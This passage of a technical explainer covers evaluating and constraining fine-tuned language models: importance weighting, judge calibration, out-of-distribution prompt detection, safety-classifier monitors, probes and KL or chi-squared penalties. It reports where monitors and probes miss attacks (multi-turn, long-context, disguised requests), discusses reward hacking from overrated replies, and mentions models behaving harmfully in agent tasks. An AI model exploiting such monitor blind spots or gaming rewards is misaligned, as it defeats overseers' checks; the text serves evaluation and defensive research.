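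The errors fit this explanation. Without the unhelpful policy, the stabilised estimates had a typical error of 0.025 on a 0-to-1 scale, almost as low as the 0.022 of a method that ranked policies well. You would expect errors this low if the estimates were all close to the logging policy's average and most of the policies were about equally good. The default settings also cap the variance of the weights at 1, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50% regardless of the log. Analysts should check effective sample size before smoothing the weights, because afterwards it mostly reflects the smoothing.

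### Faulty probabilities

The clone's results show that something else went wrong. The clone is the same model as the logging policy, so every weight should be 1, the raw effective sample size should be 100%, not 26%, and coverage should be 90% by construction, not 79.6%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the low effective sample size to small inconsistencies in the service that supplied the probabilities, including rounding differences that add up over a response. If the errors in a response's log-probability follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of about 1.2 for the whole response is enough to cut the effective sample size to 26%. Over 300 tokens with independent errors, that is a typical error of about 7% per token.

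The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of inaccurate probabilities from that of poor overlap. In their simulation with exact probabilities, though, coverage fell from over 80% for sequences of 25 tokens to under 1% for 400 tokens, unless the two policies were very similar. The error of the weighted estimates grew 20- to 50-fold. So length can ruin overlap even when the probabilities are exact, at least if tokens are independent, as they were in the simulation.

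The recommended minimum coverage for relying on logged responses is 70%. Coverage below that is a sensible warning sign, but the benchmark hardly tests the threshold, since it has one policy at 80% and none between 49% and 80%. Coverage above 70% isn't reassuring either, because surprisal per token measures how predictable the wording is. A bland reply can therefore count as typical even if the new model would almost never send it.

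### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The system draws N responses to each prompt and keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the importance weights then don't require any token probabilities. Let u be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that score below a given response. That response wins only if all N − 1 competitors score lower, so without ties its weight is

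w = N × u^(N−1).

Positivity can't fail here, because the system only ever chooses among responses that the original model wrote. No weight can exceed N either. But overlap still collapses. Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average squared weight is N² / (2N − 1), and

ESS / n = (2N − 1) / N², or roughly 2 / N.

That is 44% for N = 4, 12% for N = 16 and 0.8% for N = 256.

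Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with three small language models and two scoring models. They stored 512 responses to each of 3,973 prompts, treated one as the logged response and used the others to estimate its rank. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. The formula gives 31 at N = 256. Estimating ranks from a limited pool of responses makes the weights more uneven, which lowers the effective sample size.

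Their main estimator predicts how often the chosen answers are correct and uses the weighted logged responses to fix errors in that prediction. At N = 256, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75% to 90% of runs, depending on the models. Weighting without a prediction raised this to 92% to 95%, but the intervals were 63 to 74 percentage points wide, too wide to help choose a policy.

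The choice of N matters because a poor scoring model can score wrong answers above right ones. For one pairing of models, N = 1 was best, and picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy did harm in 73% of runs. A more cautious rule, which goes above N = 1 only if the lower confidence limit on the improvement is positive, reduced this to 14%. In theory the rule should do harm at most 5% of the time, but the proof assumes a large sample, and there were only 25 effective prompts. When N = 512 was also allowed, the rule did harm in 33% of runs.

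### Ways around poor overlap

If the log can't support weighting whole responses, the shop has several alternatives, each of which adds an assumption.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh responses | Access to the new model and a judge | The judge is as accurate, on average, for the new model as for the old one |
| Coarser actions | A label for each response, such as its tool or style | Responses with the same label do equally well, on average, under both models |
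| Matching by meaning | Fresh responses, human scores for logged ones and a measure of similarity | The judge makes similar errors on similar responses |
| A learned simulator | Logged conversations | The simulator is accurate for actions that the log rarely contains |

### Generating fresh responses

The shop can have the new model draft replies to old emails without sending them, so its replies don't need to overlap with the logged ones. But no customer has read the drafts, so they have no outcomes and the shop needs another way to score them.

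Landesberg and Narayan used a small sample of the logging policy's responses to learn how the cheap judge's scores translate into oracle scores, then applied that translation to fresh responses from each target policy. Averaged over all settings, this method ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly. With about 5,000 prompts and oracle scores for 5% of them, it ranked 99% correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring every response with GPT-5. Adding the weighted log did not improve accuracy (94.1% with it, 94.4% without).

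The translation is based on the old model's responses, so it may not suit the new model's. For example, a judge that gives longer replies higher scores will overrate a model that rambles. The researchers therefore propose an audit. The oracle scores 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses, and a statistical test checks whether the average prediction error is zero. The clone, parallel-universes and premium policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed because its true scores, on a 0-to-1 scale, averaged 0.31 lower than predicted.

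In a second experiment, on programming problems, the original gap reappeared in the judge scores. One policy deliberately wrote buggy code, and 31% of its programs got judge scores in the range of the logging policy's lowest tenth. There was little data in that range for learning the translation, and the predictions were 0.28 too high. In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065.

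The audit checks only the average. If the judge overrates replies to angry customers and underrates replies to polite ones, the errors can cancel out, so the shop should repeat the audit for any group it cares about.

### Coarser actions

Logged responses overlap more with a new model's responses if the action is defined as a general choice, such as whether to apologise, instead of the exact text. Two models that never write the same reply may both apologise in half of their replies.

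*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) reduces each response from a health-advice chatbot to the tool it used (web search, code, email or none) and its style (concise or detailed), which leaves eight possible actions. In a pilot with seven users and 280 rated responses, at most 0.29% of the importance weights exceeded the limit of 50. By contrast, the raw weights for whole responses in Causal Judge Evaluation were unusable.

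A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated reward, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one, though the 95% intervals overlapped. But it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. There were only seven users across four groups, fewer than two per group on average, so this result is a reason to check subgroups but is too weak to show that the policy harms such users.

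The method assumes that the old system chose the tool and the style independently, given the recorded facts about the conversation. It also requires the language model to stay the same. The log can therefore help decide when the chatbot should search the web, but it can't show what would happen if another model wrote the replies.

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula for the error that arises when the language model changes. Its method, PolicyLift, learns a small set of codes for responses, such as different tones or strategies. The true value of a new policy equals the value estimated from the codes plus a "deployment gap", the average difference in outcomes between the new and old systems' responses with the same code. Suppose 70% of customers were satisfied after the old model's apologies, but the new model's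 apologies are three pages long and satisfy only 40%. An estimate based on the code "apology" will then be 30 percentage points too high, even with perfect overlap.

The gap is zero if the two systems write the same mix of responses within each code, or if all responses with the same code do equally well. PolicyLift meets the first condition by using only responses from the old system. It chooses a code, then draws responses until one has that code. If the old system uses the code in 5% of its responses, this takes 20 draws on average. PolicyLift also excludes codes whose propensity is below a threshold, much like the support constraints in offline reinforcement learning. Because the old system writes every response, PolicyLift can be used to improve the shop's existing chatbot but not to evaluate a replacement.

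### Matching responses by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares whole responses by meaning instead of probability. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. OTROPE then weights the logged responses to resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible.

It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance over which one collection has to move to become the other. In the basic version, the weights on the logged responses are free to take any values that sum to 1. The best solution is then simply to match each new response with the nearest logged one. A logged response that is nearest to 30 of 1,000 new responses gets a weight of 0.03. The estimate is

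average judge score of the new responses + Σ wᵢ × (human scoreᵢ − judge scoreᵢ), summed over the logged responses.

If the judge overrates the logged replies that most resemble the new model's, the second term lowers the estimate. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow if either the weighted log comes to match the new model's responses or the judge's scores come to match the human ones. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled cases, OTROPE had lower errors than the alternatives as the two policies became more different. Ordinary importance weights were almost all close to zero, so they barely corrected the judge.

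That simulation used numbers drawn from bell curves, not text. The researchers also report better results than existing methods on real language-model evaluations, but OTROPE still depends on distances between embeddings. "We have approved your refund" and "We have not approved your refund" may have embeddings that are close together, although customers will react to them very differently. OTROPE also finds a nearest logged response however far away it is, so the shop should check the distances as well as the estimate. A large distance means that the log contains nothing similar.

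### Conversations and agents

Fresh drafts work less well when a reply affects what happens next. The shop can generate a new answer to a customer's first email, but the log contains only the customer's reaction to the old one. An agent that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or editing files, may also do damage during a test.

Weighting gets even harder in these cases, because the weights multiply across responses as well as tokens. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead train a simulator on logged interactions to predict what the new agent would see after each action. In their experiments, the simulator ranked agents more accurately than standard weighting methods, but they acknowledge that its errors can still build up over successive steps. Because it learns from the old agent's interactions, it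 has the least data about actions that only the new agent would take.

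## Flagging prompts outside a language model's fine-tuning data

Before the new chatbot answers an email, the shop may want to know whether the email resembles the prompts that shaped the model's behaviour. The answer depends on which training data the email is compared with. A language model usually learns from several kinds of data in turn, and an email can be of a type that is common in the first kind but missing from the rest.

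| Training data | Contents | What training does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training text | Web pages, academic papers, code | Teaches the model to predict every token |
| Demonstrations | Prompts with good answers | Often teaches it to predict only the answer |
| Preference comparisons | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | Makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | Prompts with a way of scoring answers | Makes high-scoring answers more likely |

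*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the institute AI2, describes all four layers. The first is by far the largest. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) gives 5.9 trillion tokens of general pre-training text, another 100 billion tokens aimed at maths, code and reasoning, and about 2.15 million demonstrations. Almost any email will resemble something in trillions of tokens, so comparing prompts with the pre-training text would rarely flag anything.

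The later layers of training data matter more for safety because developers use them to teach the model how to behave. Anthropic concluded on its Alignment Science Blog that a gap in these layers was largely responsible for Claude 4's harmful behaviour in simulated agent tasks. The vast majority of the model's training data on good conduct was ordinary chat without tool use, and in the agent tasks it reverted to what it had learned in pre-training.

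### Raw likelihood and the likelihood ratio

The simplest score is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the prompt. But log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long prompts nearly always look less likely than short ones. Here are invented figures for a chatbot fine-tuned on refund emails:

| Prompt | Tokens | Log-probability, pre-trained model | Log-probability, fine-tuned model | Difference |
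| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical refund email | 200 | −520 | −430 | +90 |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | 7 | −12 | −14 | −2 |

Raw likelihood makes the refund email look far stranger than the question about Peru. Averaging over tokens doesn't fix this, because the question is easier to predict and still scores higher, at −2.0 per token compared with −2.15 for the email.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in the last column, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Predictable wording raises both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels out. The paper divides the pre-trained model's probability by the fine-tuned model's, so high scores mean unfamiliar text, but the ranking is the same. In one test, the familiar texts were long newsgroup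 posts and the unfamiliar ones were short sentences from film reviews. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, raw likelihood ranked the unfamiliar text as more suspicious in only 0.8% of comparisons, while the ratio did so in nearly all of them.

### The ratio as a propensity

The likelihood ratio is closely related to the propensity score. Suppose somebody mixes fine-tuning texts with general texts, and a share ρ of the mixture comes from the fine-tuning set. Write f(x) for the probability of text x in the fine-tuning set and g(x) for its probability in general text. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x came from the fine-tuning set is

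e(x) = ρf(x) / [ρf(x) + (1 − ρ)g(x)].

Dividing by 1 − e(x) gives the odds:

e(x) / (1 − e(x)) = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [f(x) / g(x)].

An ideal classifier trained to distinguish fine-tuning text from general text would output e(x), the probability that text x came from the fine-tuning set. If the fine-tuned model's probabilities match f, the distribution of fine-tuning text, and the pre-trained model's match g, the distribution of general text, then the likelihood ratio between the models equals the classifier's odds, e(x)/(1 − e(x)), up to a constant factor. The ratio then acts as a propensity for being in the fine-tuning set. Its inverse is the importance weight each fine-tuning text would need for the set to represent general text.

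This link is an inference from Bayes' rule, whereas Zhang and colleagues justify the ratio by treating the pre-trained model as a stand-in for the unknown distribution of unfamiliar text. Cut-offs from causal inference don't automatically carry over, because the ratio f/g at a given propensity depends on how much of the mixture is fine-tuning text. A propensity of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of 1/9 if half of the mixture is fine-tuning text, but to a ratio of 11 if only 1% is.

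The shop could also train such a classifier directly, but it might separate the texts too well. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with the internal features of four safety classifiers, which are models that rate how harmful a prompt is. For three of them, the new classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, and all 300 old prompts got the minimum permitted weight. Because these weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally indicate excellent overlap.

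Some of that separation was spurious. When Leong randomly split one classifier's unshifted prompts into two groups, the method still separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did little better than chance on held-out prompts. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions produced usable weights for two of the safety classifiers on the one kind of shift tested.

### When the ratio does not measure familiarity

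The derivation requires a model that has learned to predict whole prompts, and many fine-tuned models haven't. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, for example, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) trained theirs to predict only the answer, which changes the probability of a prompt only as a side effect. In reinforcement learning, a prompt can appear many times without the model learning to predict it, and the ratio for an answer depends on its reward as well as how common it was. Preference training can make a rejected answer less likely even though it was in the data.

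Zhang and colleagues had trouble when they applied the ratio to questions for specialised chatbots. The table shows how often the ratio ranked an unfamiliar question as more suspicious than a familiar one, depending on which text they scored.

| Chatbot and unfamiliar questions | Question only | Answer only | Answer, given the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 21% | 64% | 74% |
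| Maths, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 13% | 61% | 75% |
| Maths, PIQA (everyday physics) | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Law, SQuAD | 25% | 91% | 39% |
| Law, BoolQ | 39% | 89% | 13% |
| Law, PIQA | 92% | 99% | 0.5% |

The paper attributes the failures in the first column to short, uninformative questions. But an uninformative score would be right about half the time, and at 13% the ratio was usually wrong. Another possible explanation is that the model was trained only on answers. Scoring the answer alone was the only version that beat chance in every row, but it requires the model to answer first, which is too late to stop an action such as a payment.

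These tests used Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The ratio's assumption failed in the test on spam text messages, where raw likelihood was right 96% of the time and the ratio 87%. Spammers misspell words deliberately, as attackers can, so a model of ordinary language is a poor stand-in for such text.

### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a method that compares the meaning of each prompt with a collection of safe ones. T3 uses three embedding models, each of which turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and takes four measurements from each list. For two of them, it draws a ball around each safe prompt, large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many contain it. For the other two, it draws a ball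 around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other incoming prompts, and records the safe prompts inside. A statistical model fitted to the measurements of safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's 12 measurements are.

For most of the tests, T3 was trained on about 40,000 examples, with no harmful benchmark data. The table shows the share of safe prompts it flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of harmful ones.

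| Benchmark | T3 | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2% | 52% |
| Davidson (hate speech on Twitter) | 4% | 11% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17% | 14% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17% | 67% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59% | 36% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 88% | 73% |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 88% | 74% |

T3's two best results are on tweets, while its safe prompts are mostly instructions to a chatbot, so it could do well there by telling tweets from instructions, whether or not they are harmful. No method did significantly better than chance when the safe and harmful examples both came from hh-rlhf, a collection of chatbot conversations. Ganguly and colleagues explain that even the "safe" examples in hh-rlhf contain a lot of toxic language, yet their appendix lists it among the sources of T3's safe training data.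 T3 can also detect harmful prompts that don't differ obviously in style from safe ones. It ranked 98% of comparisons correctly against an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions.

The low false-alarm rates also depend on the incoming prompts arriving together. Without the two measurements that use other incoming prompts, the rate rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. Those measurements would probably help least with a single attack among a thousand normal emails. A ball around the attack must expand to reach k normal emails, and would then contain roughly as many safe prompts as a ball around any other email. This prediction follows from how the measurements are defined, and still needs testing on a shop's own traffic.

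T3 correctly ranked between 97.7% and 98.2% of comparisons on one benchmark across 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues say it learned only from English. But their appendix lists only harmful prompts for the other languages. A detector that flagged every Japanese email, including harmless ones from the shop's customers, would therefore pass the Japanese test.

### Detecting a change in traffic

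A monitor can look for a change in the whole stream of emails instead of judging them one at a time. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with the distribution of scores for earlier, harmless prompts. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The remaining runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. But the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so the result doesn't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy.

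The monitor also raised false alarms when harmless prompts were more varied. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. In a simulation, a fifth of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected it at least 80% of the time. A method that accumulates small deviations needed only 4% to change but took about 930 prompts, and neither method would stop the first dangerous email.

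Updating the model can break a detector even if the emails stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that safety classifiers based on embeddings performed much worse after the embeddings drifted by only 1% to 2%. At the largest drift tested, the classifiers' high-confidence predictions were right 36% of the time. So the shop would have to recheck its detectors after every update.

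### Long contexts and conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes, small classifiers that here use a language model's internal features to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations, but the tests included requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

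| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |

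Averaging scores across a million-token prompt dilutes the signal from a 100-token request, which makes up only 0.01% of the prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this, but false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer, just as they do in a long robot run. One version with more attention heads raised false alarms on 82% of the long, harmless prompts. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much. Scoring short windows worked nearly as well without that training.

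Multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The probes missed at least a quarter of these attacks in every row, even though their training data included similar conversations, so training on the right format wasn't enough.

### Familiar words in a new combination

Suppose the shop's fine-tuning set has 10,000 prompts. Refund requests make up 40%, prompts with access to the payment system 20%, and prompts with permission to change records 25%. If these features were independent, about 200 prompts would have all three, but none does. In the refund prompts the model only drafted replies, in the prompts with payment system access it only looked things up, and in the prompts with permission to change records it only changed stock records.

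The shop now lets the chatbot pay refunds itself. The prompt contains a typical 200-token refund email from a customer and ten tokens of instructions saying that the model can make payments. Most of the scores would probably miss the change.

| Score | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Raw likelihood | Misses it, because the wording is common |
| Likelihood ratio | Misses it. If the email adds 90 and the new instructions subtract 10, the total is still +80 |
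| Mahalanobis distance on average features | Misses it, because the new instructions are under 5% of the tokens |
| T3 | Misses it, because the nearest safe prompts are other refund emails |
| Monitor of safety-classifier scores | Misses it, because the email is harmless |
| Probe for cyberattacks | Misses it, because there is no attack |
| Count of task, tool and permission combinations | Flags it, because the count is zero |

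These results are inferences from how each score works. *AP-OOD* (2026) supports the third result with an example in which averaging over tokens makes familiar and unfamiliar sequences indistinguishable. Its method uses information from individual tokens, which might help here if the permission tokens look unusual beside a refund request.

Counting combinations is the same check as looking for empty groups in the refund log, and a decision tree could automate it. The check works only if the shop records the features that matter. It also produces many flags, because ten tasks, 20 tools and five permission levels make 1,000 combinations. Most of the empty ones will be harmless, so the shop could start with those that let the model spend money or delete records.

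Some evidence suggests that such gaps matter. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misuse seen when the model operated a graphical interface were much rarer or absent in text-only tests. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

### Whether a flag predicts bad behaviour

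None of these detection results shows that a model behaves worse on flagged prompts. To find out, the shop would have to run the model on flagged and unflagged prompts and compare how well it behaves. Simulated deployments are a safe way to do this for agents. Anthropic runs them with Petri, its open-source tool for auditing models, and reviews the results by hand.

Suppose the chatbot misbehaves on 30 of 1,000 flagged prompts and 10 of 1,000 unflagged ones. If the flagged prompts are also longer and harder, that could explain the difference, so the shop should compare them with unflagged prompts of the same length and difficulty. If the chatbot misbehaves on 30 in 1,000 of those too, the flag doesn't help predict misbehavior once length and difficulty are known. The shop would also need to repeat the test with kinds of unfamiliar prompt that it didn't use to choose the score or threshold.

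Open models let researchers test which layer of training data matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, including Olmo 3, whose developers disclosed the training data and released a checkpoint after each stage of later training. Researchers could calculate a separate flag for each layer and see which one best predicts misbehaviour. They could then fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of the missing combination and another on the same amount of unrelated data. If only the first copy improves, the gap in the data probably contributed to the misbehaviour.

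## Keeping a fine-tuned model within its base model's coverage

Flagging unfamiliar prompts doesn't control what a model writes in reply to familiar ones. Suppose the shop improves its chatbot with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to predict which replies customers prefer. Without a constraint, training would push the chatbot towards the highest-scoring replies, however strange. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the best policy would then give all its probability to those replies, even with a perfect reward.

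Developers usually keep a fine-tuned model within the coverage of its base model, the language model from which fine-tuning starts, by penalising it for diverging from that model. This penalty is the closest equivalent in language models to the support constraints of offline reinforcement learning.

### The KL penalty

Write π for the fine-tuned model, π₀ for the base model and r for the reward. Training maximises

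average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, with sums over all possible replies y, this is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)] = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*, the base model reweighted by the exponentiated reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

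If the base model could never write a reply, π₀ is zero for that reply, and so is π*. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) therefore describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy within the base model's support. But a language model gives nearly every reply some probability, so the penalty rules out almost no replies. In practice it limits how much a reply's probability can grow, and the limit depends heavily on β. Suppose the base model writes a reply once in a million times, and that reply earns 1 point more reward than every other. With β at 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the fine-tuned model writes it 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰, and the model writes the reply 99.8% of the time.

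The penalty developers specify may also differ from the one training applies. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible replies, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues examined two common estimation formulas, each of which can go into the reward or directly into the training loss. Only one of the four combinations gives the right gradient on average. In another, the penalty's average gradient is zero whatever the value of β, so it adds noise without restraining the model. The version used by the popular GRPO algorithm is also biased, although it trained stably in their experiments. The shop should therefore measure how far its finished model has moved from the base model instead of inferring it from β.

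### The price of one unlikely reply

Suppose fine-tuning raises the one-in-a-million reply to 10% and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. Always sending a reply that the base model already sends 35% of the time costs about the same. A KL budget therefore treats settling on a common reply and adopting a nearly unheard-of one as equally large changes.

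Chi-squared divergence, which squares the probability ratio, separates them clearly. It is about 1.9 for the common reply, and for the rare one it is

0.1² / 0.000001 + 0.9² / 0.999999 − 1 ≈ 10,000.

The identity ESS / n = 1 / (1 + χ²) implies that a million replies from the base model would be only about as useful for judging the second policy as 100 from the second policy itself. The reply that the second policy sends a tenth of the time would appear only about once in the million.

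*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this weakness can make the penalty ineffective when the reward model makes occasional enormous errors. Suppose a reply's score is too high by at least M with probability 1/M². One reply in a trillion is then overrated by a million points or more. Giving those replies a combined probability of 0.1% raises the average score by at least 1,000 and adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence. The other 99.9% of replies are no better than before. If large errors are rare enough (light-tailed, in the paper's terms), weakening the penalty leads to better policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post on the same work, notes that a cap on the probability ratio still gives a useful policy when errors are heavy-tailed. With a cap of 10, the combined probability of the overrated replies could rise only from one in a trillion to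 ten in a trillion.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build the stricter divergence into training. Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies that people have compared and needs no separate reward model. DPO starts by rearranging the formula for π*:

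r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z.

When two replies to the same prompt are compared, the Z terms cancel. The difference in reward then depends only on the two probability ratios, and DPO adjusts the model until those ratios predict people's choices as well as possible. χPO changes one line. Where DPO uses log w, with w for the ratio, χPO uses

w + log w.

The new term comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a reply's probability to exactly zero, which makes the rearrangement fail.

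The ratio can grow to roughly e^(R/β) with a KL penalty, where R is the largest possible reward, but only to roughly 1 + R/β with the mixed penalty. In the example above, the mixed penalty would limit the one-in-a-million reply to about nine in a million with β at 0.1, and to 18 in a million with β at 0.05.

An example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows why this matters when data are missing. Suppose the base model answers complaints with an apology half of the time, a voucher or a free-return label once in 2,000 times each, and otherwise a form letter. The apology is worth 0.5 and the form letter 0. The shop knows that one of the two rare replies is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare reply appears in 1,000 comparisons. The data then don't show which one is better, and training may favour the free-return label even if it is the worthless one.

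| Method, with β at 0.05 | Sends the label | Sends the apology | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 96% | 4% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.50 |

χPO never discovers the voucher, but it keeps to the reply for which there is evidence. A larger β would have rescued DPO here. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no value of β does.

Their main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy, called the comparator. With n comparisons of replies drawn from the base model, and a suitably chosen β, χPO falls short of the comparator by at most a constant times

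V e^(2R) × √(C log(|Π| / δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of candidate models and V limits the range of rewards that those models can imply. C is the average ratio of the comparator's probability to the base model's, taken over the comparator's own replies. It is a form of concentrability, and only the comparator has to be well covered, as with other pessimistic methods. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose.

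C is also the expected squared importance weight, so n / C is the effective sample size. The paper doesn't draw this connection, but it follows from the definitions, and the error bound can be rewritten as proportional to 1 / √ESS. For a comparator with C = 2, 10,000 comparisons are worth 5,000. For a policy that sends the one-in-a-million reply 10% of the time, they are worth one. (The paper defines chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, so the 10,000 calculated above would be 5,000 there, and C is one plus twice the divergence.)

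The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one reply depend on the difference in reward, and that the candidate models include the best policy under the mixed penalty. The best β depends on C, which the developer may not know, and a β chosen without it gives a bound that grows with C instead of its square root. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when rewards run from 0 to 1 but about 22,000 when they run from 0 to 5. If a model other than the base model wrote the replies that people compared, that model is the logging policy, so a small C relative to the base model doesn't guarantee a small bound.

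### Measuring the tail directly

A developer who can't retrain a model can still check how far it has moved. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for this kind of comparison. For policies π and π₀ and a threshold N, it is the chance that a reply drawn from π has a probability ratio of at least N:

Cov_N(π ‖ π₀) = P[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N].

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, and the coverage profile describes the ratio's upper tail. The two policies with a KL divergence of about 1.06 nats have very different tails. At N = 1,000, the profile is zero for the policy that always sends the common reply and 10% for the one that adopts the rare reply.

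Chen and colleagues use the coverage profile to study pre-training, with the training data's distribution as π and the trained model as π₀. On a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence improved throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage better predicted whether any of N sampled answers would be right. Unlike the coverage profile, KL divergence also grew with sequence length.

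In that use, nobody can calculate the profile exactly, because the probabilities of the training data are unknown. But a reply's probability can be computed under both a fine-tuned model and its base model, so the shop could draw replies from its new chatbot, score each with both models and count how many reach a ratio of 1,000. If none of 1,000 replies reaches that ratio, the true share is probably below 0.3%. This method is inferred from the profile's definition, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

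Chen and colleagues also prove that, for N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N / e).

For the rare reply, with N at 100,000, this gives 10.05%, compared with the true figure of 10%. To replace the count, a KL divergence would have to be small enough to guarantee that at most one reply in 1,000 has a ratio of 1,000 or more. By the bound, that means below 0.006 nats.

A high ratio can come from a change in wording rather than a new kind of behaviour. Small differences per token multiply, so the chatbot may reach a ratio of 1,000 just by settling on one polite phrasing where the base model used thousands. Someone at the shop would have to read the flagged replies, starting with any that promise money. Both models also need the same sampling settings. Small errors in reported probabilities add up over a long reply, as they did for the clone in Causal Judge Evaluation.

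### Losing good replies

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse by removing good replies that the base model gave. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by how many replies a model has to write, on average, to produce one of the best. A model that gives one of the best replies 20% of the time needs five on average.

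Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the method on which PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms, build. In the simplest version, each reply has a score, and training changes the score by an amount proportional to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

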